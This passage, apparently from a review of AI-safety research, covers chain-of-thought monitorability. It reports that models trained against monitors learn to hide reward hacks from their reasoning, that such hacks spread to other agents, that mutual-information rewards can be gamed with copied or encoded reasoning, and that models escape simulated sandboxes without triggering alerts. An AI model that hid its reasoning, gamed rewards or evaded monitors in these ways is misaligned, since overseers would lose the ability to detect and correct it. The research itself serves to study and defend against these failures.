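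The monitor was Qwen2.5-7B, the same small model trained on the Python and mathematics tasks. It received the prompt and the reasoning but not the answer. In the Python task, the trained model earned one point for passing the visible tests. It gained another point if the monitor classified its reasoning as honest and lost one if the monitor classified it as a hack. A flagged hack therefore earned 0, an honest failure earned 1, and an honest success and an unflagged hack both earned 2.

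The table shows the results at the end of training. The Python and mathematics figures average three runs and the Lean figures average two.

| Task | Reward | Hacked attempts | Genuine successes | Monitor accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Task only | 95.7% | 3.3% | 92.5% |
| Python | Task and monitor | 72.0% | 25.4% | 28.5% |
| Mathematics | Task only | 99.1% | 0.6% | 31.9% |
| Mathematics | Task and monitor | 96.9% | 1.4% | 6.4% |
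| Lean | Task only | 85.1% | 13.6% | 16.0% |
| Lean | Task and monitor | 98.4% | 0.6% | 0.8% |

On the Python task, the penalty cut hacking by a quarter, and the model wrote many more correct programs. But undetected hacks became much more common. With the task reward alone, the monitor made 7.5 mistakes of any kind per 100 attempts, so it missed at most that many hacks. With the penalty, it made 71.5, about as many as if it had called every attempt honest. Only 28 attempts in 100 weren't hacks, so at most 28 of those mistakes were false alarms and at least 43 were missed hacks.

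For roughly the first 400 of the 1,500 training steps, the penalised model hacked less and less. Then hacking increased again, and the monitor no longer caught most of it. The earlier calculation with visible and hidden cheating follows the same pattern.

The penalty did very little to reduce hacking on the mathematics task, and on Lean the penalised model hacked more than the unpenalised one. One likely reason is that honest attempts earned less reward on those tasks. When Anwar and colleagues trained the model on the true reward instead, it solved 78% of the Python problems, but only 34% of the Lean problems and 24% of the mathematics problems.

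Three other small models followed the same pattern on the Python task. *Monitorability Is Trainable* also trained Qwen2.5-7B to pass visible tests while evading a monitor, and only 11.2% of the resulting programs were correct.

A better monitor helped in two of three runs. Anwar and colleagues repeated the mathematics experiment with a Llama model as the monitor and told it exactly which exploit to look for. In the two successful runs, hacking stayed low, and the model being trained gave about as many correct answers as it did when trained on the true reward. In the third run, the trained model hacked on nearly every attempt and the monitor's accuracy fell sharply. The only planned difference between the runs was the random seed, the number that fixes chance events such as which attempts the model samples.

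### Reasoning that nobody scored

On the mathematics and Lean tasks, monitor accuracy fell sharply during training even when the reward did not depend on the monitor or put any other pressure on the reasoning. By the end, the monitor caught about 32% of the hacks in mathematics and at most 19% in Lean.

Anwar and colleagues found the same thing when they repeated the Lean experiment with Google's Gemma-4-12B. With the task reward alone, hacking rose from 5.6% to 83.2% of attempts, and monitor accuracy fell from 73.5% to 17.1%. Accuracy fell partly because there were more hacks to miss. A monitor that labeled every attempt honest would have gone from 94% to 17% over the same run. The fall therefore doesn't prove that the reasoning became less revealing, since the model may have left its hacks out of its reasoning from the start. But the estimated information that the reasoning carried about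 the output also fell, which suggests that the reasoning did change. Either way, by the end of training the model usually hacked and the monitor usually missed it.

The Python task is an apparent exception. The monitor was still 92.5% accurate after the model was trained on the task reward alone, but it may have been reacting to thin reasoning more than to admissions of hacking. Its instructions were to count reasoning without a detailed general solution as hacking, and the unpenalised model's reasoning scored only 0.8 out of 4 when another language model rated how completely it explained the answer.

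With the penalty, this completeness score rose to 1.7 on the Python task and from 2.1 to 3.3 on the mathematics task. Monitor accuracy fell sharply on both. A score for how easily a person could follow the reasoning stayed close to its maximum throughout. A developer who relied on how clear and complete the reasoning looked would have concluded that the penalty had improved monitorability.

### How a penalty on outputs can reach the reasoning

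*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, found that a model's reasoning can become obfuscated even if developers try to protect it by penalising only bad outputs, using a monitor that never sees the reasoning. The paper identifies two mechanisms that can cause this.

The first is generalisation. A model that learns to produce safe-looking outputs may also start to produce safe-looking reasoning, even though the reasoning itself is not rewarded.

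The second mechanism arises because the model writes its reasoning first and its output depends on that reasoning, so safe-looking reasoning can make a safe-looking output more likely. Suppose half of a model's attempts mention a shortcut in the reasoning, and the output monitor flags 80% of the programs from those attempts and 40% of the others. If every program passes its tests for one point and each flag subtracts one point, the attempts that mention the shortcut score 0.2 on average and the others score 0.6. Training will therefore make the mentions rarer, even though the monitor never reads the reasoning.

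These mechanisms can't fully explain the mathematics and Lean results, because no monitor penalised the outputs in those runs. A simpler explanation is that the model could earn the reward without mentioning the hack, as in the digit-sum example.

Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, tested this situation directly. They trained pairs of models on identical prompts, using a reward that matched the request for one model and a reward that contradicted it for the other. In one task, the prompt set a word limit but the faulty reward favoured answers that exceeded it. In another, the model compared two answers that people had rated equally good, one from Google's Gemini and one from Anthropic's Claude, and the faulty reward favoured choosing Gemini's. In a third, the faulty reward favoured programs that passed some but not all of their tests.

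The models learned the behaviours that the faulty rewards reinforced. They broke the word limit every time, favoured Gemini in at least 93% of comparisons, and wrote partly broken programs in 59–67% of cases. Yet a monitor reading their reasoning flagged only 18% of these hacks on average. In the word-limit task, some answers were three times too long, even though the reasoning was mainly about staying within the limit. In the comparison task, the reasoning rarely mentioned which company's model had written each answer. Using a much stronger monitor made no difference in that task, because the reasoning contained nothing for it to detect.

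In these tasks, the prompt conflicted with the reward, so the models may have just been reasoning about the prompt. Yan and Hewitt tested this by removing the word limit from the prompt while keeping the reward for long answers. Monitoring became easier for one of the three models and harder for the other two, so the failure doesn't require an explicit conflict. However, real rewards are rarely this wrong, and a model rewarded mostly for honest work might behave differently.

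### Hacks that spread between agents

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026), four open-weight models learned to hack programming tests, and their reasoning often didn't mention the hacking. The models first read synthetic documents about the testing software, including facts that made exploits possible. They then trained on hard competition problems, earning reward for passing the flawed tests and for formatting their reasoning as required. Their instructions didn't mention hacking, and the reward didn't favour concealment.

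Hu and colleagues counted a program as a confirmed hack if it contained a known exploit, passed its tests under the flawed testing software, and failed the same tests under a stricter evaluator that blocked the exploits. They then had a language model read the reasoning that came with each confirmed hack. For the two Qwen models, the reasoning hid the exploit or presented it as legitimate in about 30% of cases. For the Llama and Gemma models, it did so in nearly all cases, mostly by leaving the exploit out. Because the same training produced such different results, a developer who had tested only the Qwen models would have greatly overestimated how well the others could be monitored.

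Ignorance doesn't seem to explain the gap. In a related experiment, the prompt described the exploits and in some versions prohibited them. Prohibitions delayed and reduced hacking but didn't stop it, and the models often hid or disguised the hacks in their reasoning. When Hu and colleagues questioned one of the Qwen models afterwards, it still recognised the exploits as reward hacks but described its own use of them as a way to prevent reward hacking.

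The hacks also spread to models that hadn't been through this training. Given ten passing programs from one of the trained models as references, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote confirmed hacks in 84.9% of its own programs, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5.5. Hu and colleagues also built chains in which each agent used passing programs from the one before. On hard tasks, a chain of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents hacked more often as it went on, and the justifications for one exploit became more common and more persuasive. Nobody updated any weights along the chain, but only programs that passed the flawed tests moved on to the next agent, which is a form of selection pressure.

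### Three monitors that passed the same offline test

All these experiments counted the hacks with held-out checks. In ordinary training, a developer may have only the monitor's readout. Zhou and Tao examined how much a developer can learn from it.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on Python problems with one visible test each and used hidden tests to identify hacks. Before training, they tested four monitors on 256 saved programs, half of them hacks. They scored each monitor by AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen hack a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest program. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor gives 1. A language model judge scored 0.505 and failed. The other three monitors passed, with scores between 0.73 and 0.78, and were used in training.

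One of the three monitors was an activation probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations instead of its text. The other two cut the model's written reasoning off partway through, had it write its final program immediately, and checked whether this matched the program it had originally submitted. An early match is suspicious because a model that hardcodes a known answer has little to work out. One version made this check at five points in the reasoning, and the other used less compute by making it only once, a quarter of the way through.

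Zhou and Tao trained three copies of the model against each monitor, changing only the random seed. The table shows how many of the final programs passed the visible test but failed a hidden one.

| Monitor | First run | Second run | Third run | Typical readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-point check | 15.6% | 93.8% | 88.3% | Median of 0 at the end of every run |
| One-point check | 93.0% | 13.3% | 9.4% | Median of 0 at the end of every run |
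| Activation probe | 95.3% | 96.9% | 96.1% | Almost 0 from the first step |

For the two checks on the reasoning, runs with a final median readout of zero had hacking rates from 9.4% to 93.8%. The range was almost as wide for each check alone. The average readout was no more reliable. With the one-point check, a developer who chose the run with the lowest average would have picked the model that hacked most, because the run with 93% hacking averaged 0.020, while the two runs with far less hacking averaged 0.127 and 0.154.

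The penalty made a low readout easy to reach. It applied only to attempts that scored as more suspicious than the average for the same problem, so it set no fixed standard for honest work. Zhou and Tao acknowledge that this design partly explains the zeros, but the important finding is that runs that behaved very differently had the same zero readout.

The activation probe failed for another reason. Zhou and Tao had validated it at the end of the program, but the training software added a short question and answer to the end of each attempt and read the probe after that. At that position the probe's score was about one in a billion from the first step, before the model could have adapted to it. The three runs that used the probe therefore had almost no monitoring, and the model hacked about as much in them as in the one run trained without a monitor, which reached 98.4%. Checking the probe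 at the position used in training should have revealed the problem.

The checks on the reasoning may have reduced heavy hacking. If the probe runs are counted as unmonitored, all four unmonitored runs ended in heavy hacking, but only three of the six runs with the checks did. If the checks had no effect, a difference at least this large in their favour would occur by chance about one time in six. Training stopped after 120 steps, and one run switched to heavy hacking only at step 96, so the runs that had not switched might have done so with more training.

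### Why accuracy before training misleads

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* helps explain why the offline test was such a poor guide. Its monitors examined programs rather than reasoning because Qwen3-4B, the monitored model, wrote its answers without reasoning first. The experiments are still a useful comparison because they used ten runs for each setting.

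The researchers built artificial monitors by taking the true label for each program and flipping a fixed share at random. These monitors made as many mistakes as real ones, but without the patterns that training can exploit in a real monitor's mistakes. Artificial monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy suppressed hacking at least as well as real monitors with the same accuracy or higher. With the 90% version, a hack earned 0.8 on average, while an honest attempt earned about 1.25.

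Four language models judged programs about equally well before other models were trained against them. During training, the more capable judges tended to lose less accuracy, and the models they judged generally hacked less.

Training against one monitor can also make other monitors less accurate. In these experiments, it reduced that monitor's accuracy by 43% and the accuracy of three monitors that had played no part in training by 30–34%. Language models seem to share weaknesses, so a developer who keeps one monitor out of training as a final check may get the same false reassurance from both, a problem that hidden tests don't have.

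Weak penalties didn't stop hacking, while stronger ones suppressed it more often. But in the most extreme setting for the activation probes, where the penalty grew with the monitor's score and had double weight, 40% of runs collapsed and the model produced only incorrect programs. Those runs would look excellent to a developer who counted only successful hacks, so developers also need to track how often the model really solves the task.

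### Small models, built-in exploits and few runs

Most of the models in these experiments had between 3 and 14 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models are thought to have. It isn't clear which way this biases the results. In a fourth task, solving simple equations, Anwar and colleagues rewarded models for giving correct answers that the monitor expected to be wrong. A model with 3 billion parameters learned to mislead the monitor almost every time, but its accuracy on the equations fell from nearly 100% to about 60%. A model with 7 billion parameters misled the monitor almost as often without the same loss of accuracy. If larger models can mislead monitors while losing less accuracy, experiments on small models could underestimate the problem.

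Frontier developers can also use much stronger monitors than Qwen2.5-7B, which would help when the reasoning still contains the evidence. Yan and Hewitt's results suggest that making the monitored model larger isn't enough to ensure that its reasoning contains that evidence. The largest model they tested, gpt-oss-120b, was about as hard to monitor as gpt-oss-20b, which has roughly a sixth as many parameters.

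Researchers also made hacks easy for the models to find. Anwar and colleagues first trained their Python models on examples of hacked programs, and they included a hint in their mathematics prompt that negative answers would receive more reward. Hu and colleagues gave their models documents about the testing software. These experiments show what can happen once a model has learned a hack that increases its reward, but not how often models find one in normal training.

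Models can find some hacks without such help. In the experiments with Qwen3-4B, the researchers left a loophole in the programming tests but gave no hints or examples. In all ten unmonitored runs on the hard problems, the model learned to exploit it. When the researchers mixed in easier problems, this happened in only six in ten runs, as one would expect if honest solutions had become more competitive with the hack. Doubling the training on the easier set made little difference.

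A single bad run shows that a control can fail, but the small number of runs in these experiments seriously limits any estimate of how often it does. Zhou and Tao got opposite outcomes by changing only the seed, and the improved Llama monitor failed in one of three runs. If a control failed in 30% of training runs, an experiment with three runs would miss the failure about a third of the time, so three good runs are weak evidence that a control is safe.

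The pressure in these experiments may also be unusually strong. In Anwar and colleagues' Python task, the monitor's verdict could change the reward by two points, twice as much as passing the tests. OpenAI accidentally graded the reasoning of some released models during training, and its study of the effects, *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (2026), found no clear loss of monitorability, although it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. OpenAI still expects that enough pressure of this kind would degrade monitorability, and it continues to avoid deliberately grading reasoning.

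## Experiments that keep reasoning informative

A monitor can stop working even when nobody scores the reasoning. However, *Monitorability as a Free Gift* reports that ordinary reinforcement learning sometimes makes reasoning easier to monitor early in training, but that this depends heavily on the training data. Some researchers have therefore tried rewarding informative reasoning directly.

### How the mutual-information reward works

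Anwar and colleagues reward a model for reasoning that helps to predict its own output. The model makes several attempts at the same prompt, each with a reasoning text and an output. The training software takes each output and calculates how likely the model would be to write it after each of the reasoning texts in the group. An attempt earns a positive reward if its output is more likely after its own reasoning than after the group's reasoning on average:

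reward = log p(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log [ (1/K) Σₖ p(oᵢ | x, zₖ) ]

Here x is the prompt, oᵢ and zᵢ are the output and reasoning of attempt i, and the sum runs over all K reasoning texts in the group. The average of this quantity over many attempts is a conservative estimate of the mutual information between reasoning and output.

Suppose a model attempts the digit-sum task four times, each time writing either a general program or a hardcoded one. It writes the hardcoded program 80% of the time after reasoning that mentions hardcoding, and 10% of the time after reasoning that describes a general method.

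| Attempt | Reasoning | Program | Probability after its own reasoning | Average over all four texts | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mentions hardcoding | Hardcoded | 0.8 | 0.275 | +1.07 |
| 2 | General method | Hardcoded | 0.1 | 0.275 | −1.01 |
| 3 and 4 | General method | General | 0.9 | 0.725 | +0.22 |

The second attempt scores badly because its reasoning points to the wrong program. The openly described hack scores best, so this reward doesn't discourage hacking by itself. When a monitor's penalty is added, a model that hacks either risks a flag by mentioning the hack or loses some of the mutual-information reward by leaving it out, while honest work can avoid both losses.

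The reward can't correct a model whose attempts are all alike. If the model always hardcoded the answers after describing a general method, the hardcoded program would be equally likely after every text, so every attempt would earn zero.

The calculation uses only the trained model's own probabilities. It doesn't use a monitor, so the model can't increase this reward by exploiting a particular monitor's weaknesses. Developers also don't have to label which attempts are hacks or decide in advance which misbehaviour to look for. But some of the rewarded information may have nothing to do with misbehaviour. Anwar and colleagues prove that if training only adds to the reasoning, an ideal monitor will do at least as well as before on every property of the output, and better on at least one. Real training can also remove text, so this isn't guaranteed.

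### Training against a monitor with the extra reward

Anwar and colleagues repeated their three experiments with the monitor in the reward and added the mutual-information term. They used groups of 16 attempts, divided each reward by output length, and capped it. In the Python task, the cap was half a point, compared with one point for passing the visible tests. The table shows how the results changed with the added term.

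| Task | Hacked attempts | Genuine successes | Genuine successes when trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 72.0% → 11.9% | 25.4% → 71.2% | 78.3% |
| Mathematics | 96.9% → 1.3% | 1.4% → 19.0% | 23.6% |
| Lean | 98.4% → 25.8% | 0.6% → 23.3% | 34.1% |

The term greatly reduced hacking in all three tasks. In mathematics, the improved Llama monitor had failed in one of three runs without the term, but hacking stayed near zero with it. With Google's Gemma model on the Lean task, hacking fell from 97.6% to 18.4%.

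These runs give less evidence about whether the monitor could catch the remaining hacks. On the Python task its accuracy rose from 28.5% to 88.9%, but a monitor that called every attempt honest would have scored 88.1%. On Lean its accuracy was only 51.2%, or about 49 mistakes per 100 attempts. Only about 26 of every 100 attempts were hacks, so at least 23 of those mistakes were false alarms. Lean was also the task where the estimated information and the monitor's accuracy were only weakly related to begin with, which may explain why the term helped less there.

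For comparison, Anwar and colleagues also rewarded the model whenever the monitor reached the correct verdict, which cut hacking on Lean to 6.3%. However, a developer can give this reward only if they know which attempts are hacks, and they could then penalise the hacks directly.

### Repairing a model that already hides its hacks

*Monitorability Is Trainable*, which shares three of its four authors with the first study, uses mutual information in a separate stage after other training, with no task reward and no monitor. The paper makes two changes to the method.

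The first change concentrates training on the least informative reasoning. Average information can rise just because clear reasoning becomes clearer, without any improvement in the attempts that are hardest to monitor. The software therefore caps the rewards in each group so that roughly the top quarter of attempts all receive the same reward, and making those attempts more informative doesn't increase it.

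The second change limits how far training can alter what a given reasoning text leads to, though the model can still change which reasoning it writes. Without this limit, a model could begin its reasoning with "First" when it was about to hardcode and with "Let's" when it wasn't. The first word would predict the program perfectly, but an outside reader wouldn't know what it meant. The software measures how much the probability of each output, given the same reasoning, has changed from the starting model to the current one. It uses a chi-squared divergence, which averages the squared relative changes, and applies a penalty that grows if the total exceeds a set budget.

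The starting model was a copy of Qwen2.5-7B that had learned, under pressure from a monitor, to hide its hacks. The table shows how it performed on 192 new Python problems before and after several kinds of training. Recall is the share of hacks that a fixed monitor flagged from the reasoning alone.

| Training | Hacked programs | Correct programs | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
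| None (starting model) | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Full method | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| Without the limit | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Without the focus on the least informative reasoning | 25.6% | 34.0% | 47.7% | 13.8% |
| Reward for longer reasoning | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |

The full method still missed most hacks, but it made them much rarer, so undetected hacks fell from about 850 per 1,000 programs to about 170. Removing the limit raised recall and cut undetected hacks to about 50, but it made the results worse in two ways that recall doesn't measure. More than two-thirds of the programs failed without hacking the tests, and the monitor flagged one in five of the programs that weren't hacks.

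The last row controls for length. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that longer reasoning is typically easier to monitor, and the full method made the reasoning more than four times as long. A model rewarded only for length wrote about as much (233 tokens on average, compared with 237), but the monitor caught only 3.9% of its hacks. Extra length therefore explains little of the improvement.

A test on models with no known damage supports this. Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on three sets of harmful requests, then had a monitor read part of its reasoning and predict whether the answer would be safe. On one set, HarmBench, the monitor's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on safe and unsafe answers) rose from 63.8% to 74.6%, even though the reasoning became shorter. Rewarding length reduced it to 58.6%.

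### Revealing a hack or replacing it

A model can become easier to monitor in two ways. It can keep hacking but start describing the hack in its reasoning, which *Monitorability Is Trainable* calls revelation. Or it can write different reasoning and stop hacking, which is replacement. Both make the reasoning reflect the program more accurately, and the training objective doesn't favour either.

To measure replacement, the researchers gave the starting model reasoning written by the trained models and had it write only the code. It solved 47.6% of the problems, compared with 12.0% when it used its own reasoning. The trained models solved 48.2% when they wrote both the reasoning and the code. Almost all of the improvement in correct programs therefore came from the new reasoning. The starting model could turn good reasoning into correct code, but it rarely wrote such reasoning itself.

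Trained models also revealed their hacks more often in their reasoning. Nearly all the starting model's hacks checked for an input from the visible tests and returned the stored answer. Among hacks of this kind, recall rose from 1.4% to 42.4%, so the improvement doesn't come from a switch to hacks that are easier to spot. When asked to convert numbers to binary, the starting model described repeated division and then hardcoded the two visible answers. A trained model hardcoded them too, but it wrote in its reasoning that "we can hard-code the results for 8 and 18".

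The training didn't always have this effect. When one trained model was asked for the smallest number in a list, its reasoning described a solution that used Python's built-in `min` function, but the code it wrote recognised the two visible lists. The monitor missed the hack because nothing in the reasoning suggested it.

Replacement is the better outcome for users, but it requires a model that can solve the task honestly. These were basic Python problems, and the same kind of model can learn to solve most of them. On tasks it can rarely solve, revelation may be the only possible improvement.

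The method also worked on a model that had never faced a penalty on its reasoning. Synthetic documents had taught OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b to deny product defects to customers, and further documents had then taught it that a monitor would look for signs of this in its reasoning. Before the repair, the model falsely denied 55.6% of known defects, and a monitor caught 39.5% of the denials. Afterwards it denied 24.5%, and the monitor caught 93.1%. These figures average two runs, which ended with very different rates of denial. The share of denials caught rose just as much in scenarios where the model lied both before and after the repair, which again suggests that the method reveals hidden reasoning as well as replacing it.

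### Recovering reasoning lost to shortening

Developers often train models to reason more briefly because long reasoning is expensive. *Monitorability Is Trainable* tested whether the method could undo the damage this does to monitoring while keeping the reasoning short. A length penalty cut gpt-oss-120b's median reasoning length on a set of hard science questions from 881 tokens to 261. Another language model rated how complete and legible the reasoning was, and the average rating fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4.

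After the repair stage, the rating was 3.66 and the median length was 384 tokens. The model recovered 56% of the lost monitorability while keeping 80% of the token savings. On two other sets of questions, it recovered 42% and 24% of the loss and kept 82% and 73% of the savings.

This is weaker evidence than the Python results. Rewarding length did about as well here, so the mutual-information reward may have helped mainly by restoring some of the missing text. Ratings of completeness can also mislead, as they did in the earlier experiments that used a monitor during training.

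### Other ways to protect the reasoning

Developers who penalise bad outputs can also try to keep that penalty from affecting the reasoning. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* identifies two ways the penalty can affect reasoning and introduces two mitigations, which improved the trade-off between monitorability and task performance compared with regular training. The trade-off matters because developers would find it hard to adopt a mitigation that kept reasoning monitorable only by making the model less useful.

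The mutual-information reward could be combined with such protections, but there are other ways to make reasoning more informative. In *Learning to Be Monitored*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to describe how specific additions to a prompt, such as a suggested answer or pressure to underperform, affected them. In the first of three methods, the model learned from its own earlier responses, written with extra guidance to discuss the addition. The second used rewards from language model judges, and the third used guidance on responses that the model wrote during training. All three generally improved monitorability, but developers have to choose the influences in advance.

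Fu and colleagues also found a problem with how researchers measure such improvements. Suppose a model gives a certain answer 80% of the time when the prompt suggests it and 40% of the time otherwise. The suggestion may then have caused only half of the answers that match it. If a monitor flags 60% of the matching answers, it could be catching all of those the suggestion caused or only a fifth of them. A common score uses the optimistic figure. In one test on logic problems, training raised a score based on the optimistic figure by 12.45 points but lowered one based on the pessimistic figure by 6.22.

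### Gaming the mutual-information reward

Estimated mutual information is a proxy for useful reasoning, so a model might learn to exploit it, most simply by copying the answer into its reasoning. On the Lean task, 53% of the reasoning texts contained the complete output, compared with none when the model trained on the true reward. Anwar and colleagues interpret these copies mostly as drafts, since the model sometimes revised them. Removing the copied text changed the monitor's accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points on any of the three tasks.

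In the later study, removing copied code from the reasoning on the Python task lowered recall only from 37.4% to 35.6%. The researchers also tested how much a model could gain by copying, by replacing the whole reasoning text with the bare answer on 50 science questions. This raised the mutual-information score by less than 3%, so the model had little incentive to replace its reasoning.

A model may behave differently when its prompt describes the reward. Anwar and colleagues trained gpt-oss-120b with prompts that described the evaluator's criteria. With a prompt stating that predictable answers would earn more, the share of reasoning texts with at least two copies of the answer rose from 3.8% to 55.1%, and the estimated information rose by 26%. A language model judge found explicit attempts to game the reward in only about 1% of cases, including one whose reasoning contained "That yields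 high MI." The paper concludes that current models don't seem to game the reward. That conclusion looks too optimistic given the jump in copying, although the reasoning remained legible and fairly complete.

Developers can also set the reward too high. With a large cap, a 3-billion-parameter model in the Python task earned the reward with degenerate outputs that often weren't hacks. The right settings differed between models, so a developer would need held-out checks to find them.

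Coded reasoning is the most serious weakness. The extra reward depends on how well the model can interpret its own reasoning, so text that nobody else understands can score highly. Anwar and colleagues saw signs of this in the equation task, where they rewarded the model for correct answers that the monitor expected to be wrong. They trained the 3-billion-parameter model with the extra reward in five runs. In one run, the model stopped misleading the monitor. In three, it misled the monitor part of the time, for example by writing mistakes into its reasoning and then ignoring them when it gave its answer. In the fifth, it wrote heavily encoded reasoning, which had by far the highest estimated information but ruined its accuracy on the equations. A more capable model might be able to encode its reasoning and still solve the equations accurately.

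A developer could calculate the reward with another model's probabilities, so that only reasoning the other model understood would earn reward. Anwar and colleagues suggest this but haven't tested it. It would also lose part of the original advantage, because the model would again be trained to write for a particular reader. The limit in the later study makes new codes harder to invent, but *Monitorability Is Trainable* acknowledges that no training objective can guarantee that a model won't manipulate its reasoning.

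The study also leaves open whether the gains would survive further training or deliberate evasion, and one result suggests they could be fragile. When given reasoning written by the starting model, the repaired models wrote correct code only 10.8% of the time, slightly less often than the starting model did. The repair had made the old reasoning rarer without changing what it led to, so later training that brought back that reasoning could also bring back the hidden hacks.

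## Measurements, expert judgement and incidents

Most of the training experiments used small models, and researchers had made the exploits easy to find. Evidence about current frontier models comes from tests of finished models, interviews with experts and investigations of incidents. These sources rarely offer a comparison with a copy of the model trained without the control, so they are better at showing that a model has become harder to monitor than at showing why.

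### Predicting behaviour from reasoning

The most direct measure is how well a monitor can predict a model's behaviour from its reasoning. OpenAI tests this in three ways. Intervention tests change the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and check whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning that the change affected the answer. Process tests use problems with only a few valid solutions, which experts list in advance, and check whether the monitor can identify the one the model used. Outcome-property tests check whether the monitor can predict something that researchers can verify separately, such as whether a program cheats.

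OpenAI scores monitors with a metric called g-mean², and Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released the code for it. The name refers to the squared geometric mean of two rates, which is simply their product:

g-mean² = recall × (1 − false-positive rate)

A monitor that catches 80% of misbehaviour and wrongly flags 10% of acceptable behaviour scores 0.72. A monitor that flags nothing scores 0, even when misbehaviour is so rare that the monitor's accuracy is high.

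A monitor can score well and still have a practical problem, because the metric doesn't account for how common misbehaviour is. If one session in 10,000 involves misbehaviour, the monitor in this example will raise about 1,000 false alarms for every real case.

In December 2025 OpenAI found most frontier reasoning models fairly easy to monitor, although one test of sycophancy gave very low scores. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor, and monitorability changed little over two of the company's large reinforcement learning runs. OpenAI also trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied a hundredfold. A smaller model that reasoned at length could often match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computation this requires a "monitorability tax". The company trained each model only once, so chance may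 explain some of the differences.

Follow-up questions also helped. After a model had answered, OpenAI asked it a question such as whether it had used the hint, then let the monitor read the reasoning behind its reply. The reply alone helped less, so the reasoning contained information that the replies left out.

### Controlling the reasoning on request

These tests mostly measure what a model reveals when it isn't trying to hide anything. To find out what it could hide, researchers tell it to write its reasoning in a particular way and check whether it complies. They call a model's ability to do this controllability.

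OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (March 2026) reports tests of 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combined a standard benchmark problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters or to avoid certain words. The models complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. The underlying paper, *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* (Chen, McCarthy and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of a genetics problem that the model must reason about without writing "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed instructions like this 5% of the time. Models often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, but kept breaking it.

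Larger models had somewhat more control, but control fell when models reasoned for longer. It also fell more than tenfold when OLMo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model, underwent reinforcement learning on mathematics. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their control slightly.

OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at that point. It called the test a "canary", an early warning to repeat on each new model, and acknowledged that following an instruction is only a stand-in for hiding a real misaligned goal. A model that fails to write in lowercase might still leave out one incriminating sentence, and one that can avoid a word when asked may never have a reason to do so unprompted.

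### Solving problems without writing anything down

A model doesn't need to control its reasoning text if it can do the work without writing any. Researchers measure this ability by making the model answer immediately and finding the hardest problems it can still solve.

The UK AI Security Institute tracks this ability and others in models it tests before release. Taylor and colleagues reported on 2 December 2026 that many properties that monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives some of the figures. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems without writing out any steps that would take a strong competition mathematics student about 40 minutes. The limit for models the institute had tested earlier was about 6 minutes. Both times indicate how hard the problems are, not how long the models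 took.

This increase matters because a model may no longer need written reasoning for a hack that takes a few minutes of planning. But competition problems are self-contained, and a model has probably trained on many similar ones. A plan to sabotage an unfamiliar software project depends on facts that the model discovers as it works, so the 40-minute figure may overstate how much sabotage a model could plan without written reasoning.

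The institute also told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words, which fits OpenAI's earlier finding about longer reasoning. The institute has no data on how often models omit content unprompted in real use.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, published on 10 November 2026, examines what makes models better at working without written reasoning and at controlling the reasoning they do write. Models do more without written reasoning when the base model (the model before reinforcement learning) has lower perplexity, meaning that it predicts text better. Some architectural changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can each increase control over the reasoning.

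OpenAI calls the two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but it expects models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. The link with perplexity is a strong reason to expect this. Developers devote much of their computing budget to making base models predict text better, so they can't easily avoid this side effect.

The finding about reinforcement learning seems to conflict with the OLMo result from March. One possible explanation is that the OLMo run rewarded only mathematics, whereas frontier training includes many tasks that reward following instructions, a skill that could carry over to the reasoning. Either way, the March result is not a sound basis for assuming that more training will keep control low.

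### Escaping without triggering an alert

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) defines monitorability as the extent to which monitors can catch a system. This definition emphasises evasion more than OpenAI's, which is about predicting behaviour. In one of the institute's experiments, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach. The monitor had access to their actions but not their reasoning.

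According to 凤凰网, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped the weakest sandbox without triggering an alert in 45% of its attempts. Earlier models did so in less than 15% of theirs. The newest model tested, which the institute identifies only by the codename DERWENT, did so in 32%. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all its runs. If an earlier model rarely refused, undetected escapes could have made up almost as large a share of its runs. Excluding refusals makes sense for measuring what a willing model could do, but it makes 45% a poor estimate of how often this model would escape. The institute also tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off.

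The figure also combines skill at escaping with skill at avoiding notice. Suppose an earlier model escapes in 30% of its attempts and the monitor misses half of those escapes, which gives 15%. If a more capable model escapes in 90% of its attempts and the monitor still misses half, the figure rises to 45%. The increase shows that the sandbox and monitor together provide less protection than before, but not that each escape has become harder to detect.

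### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

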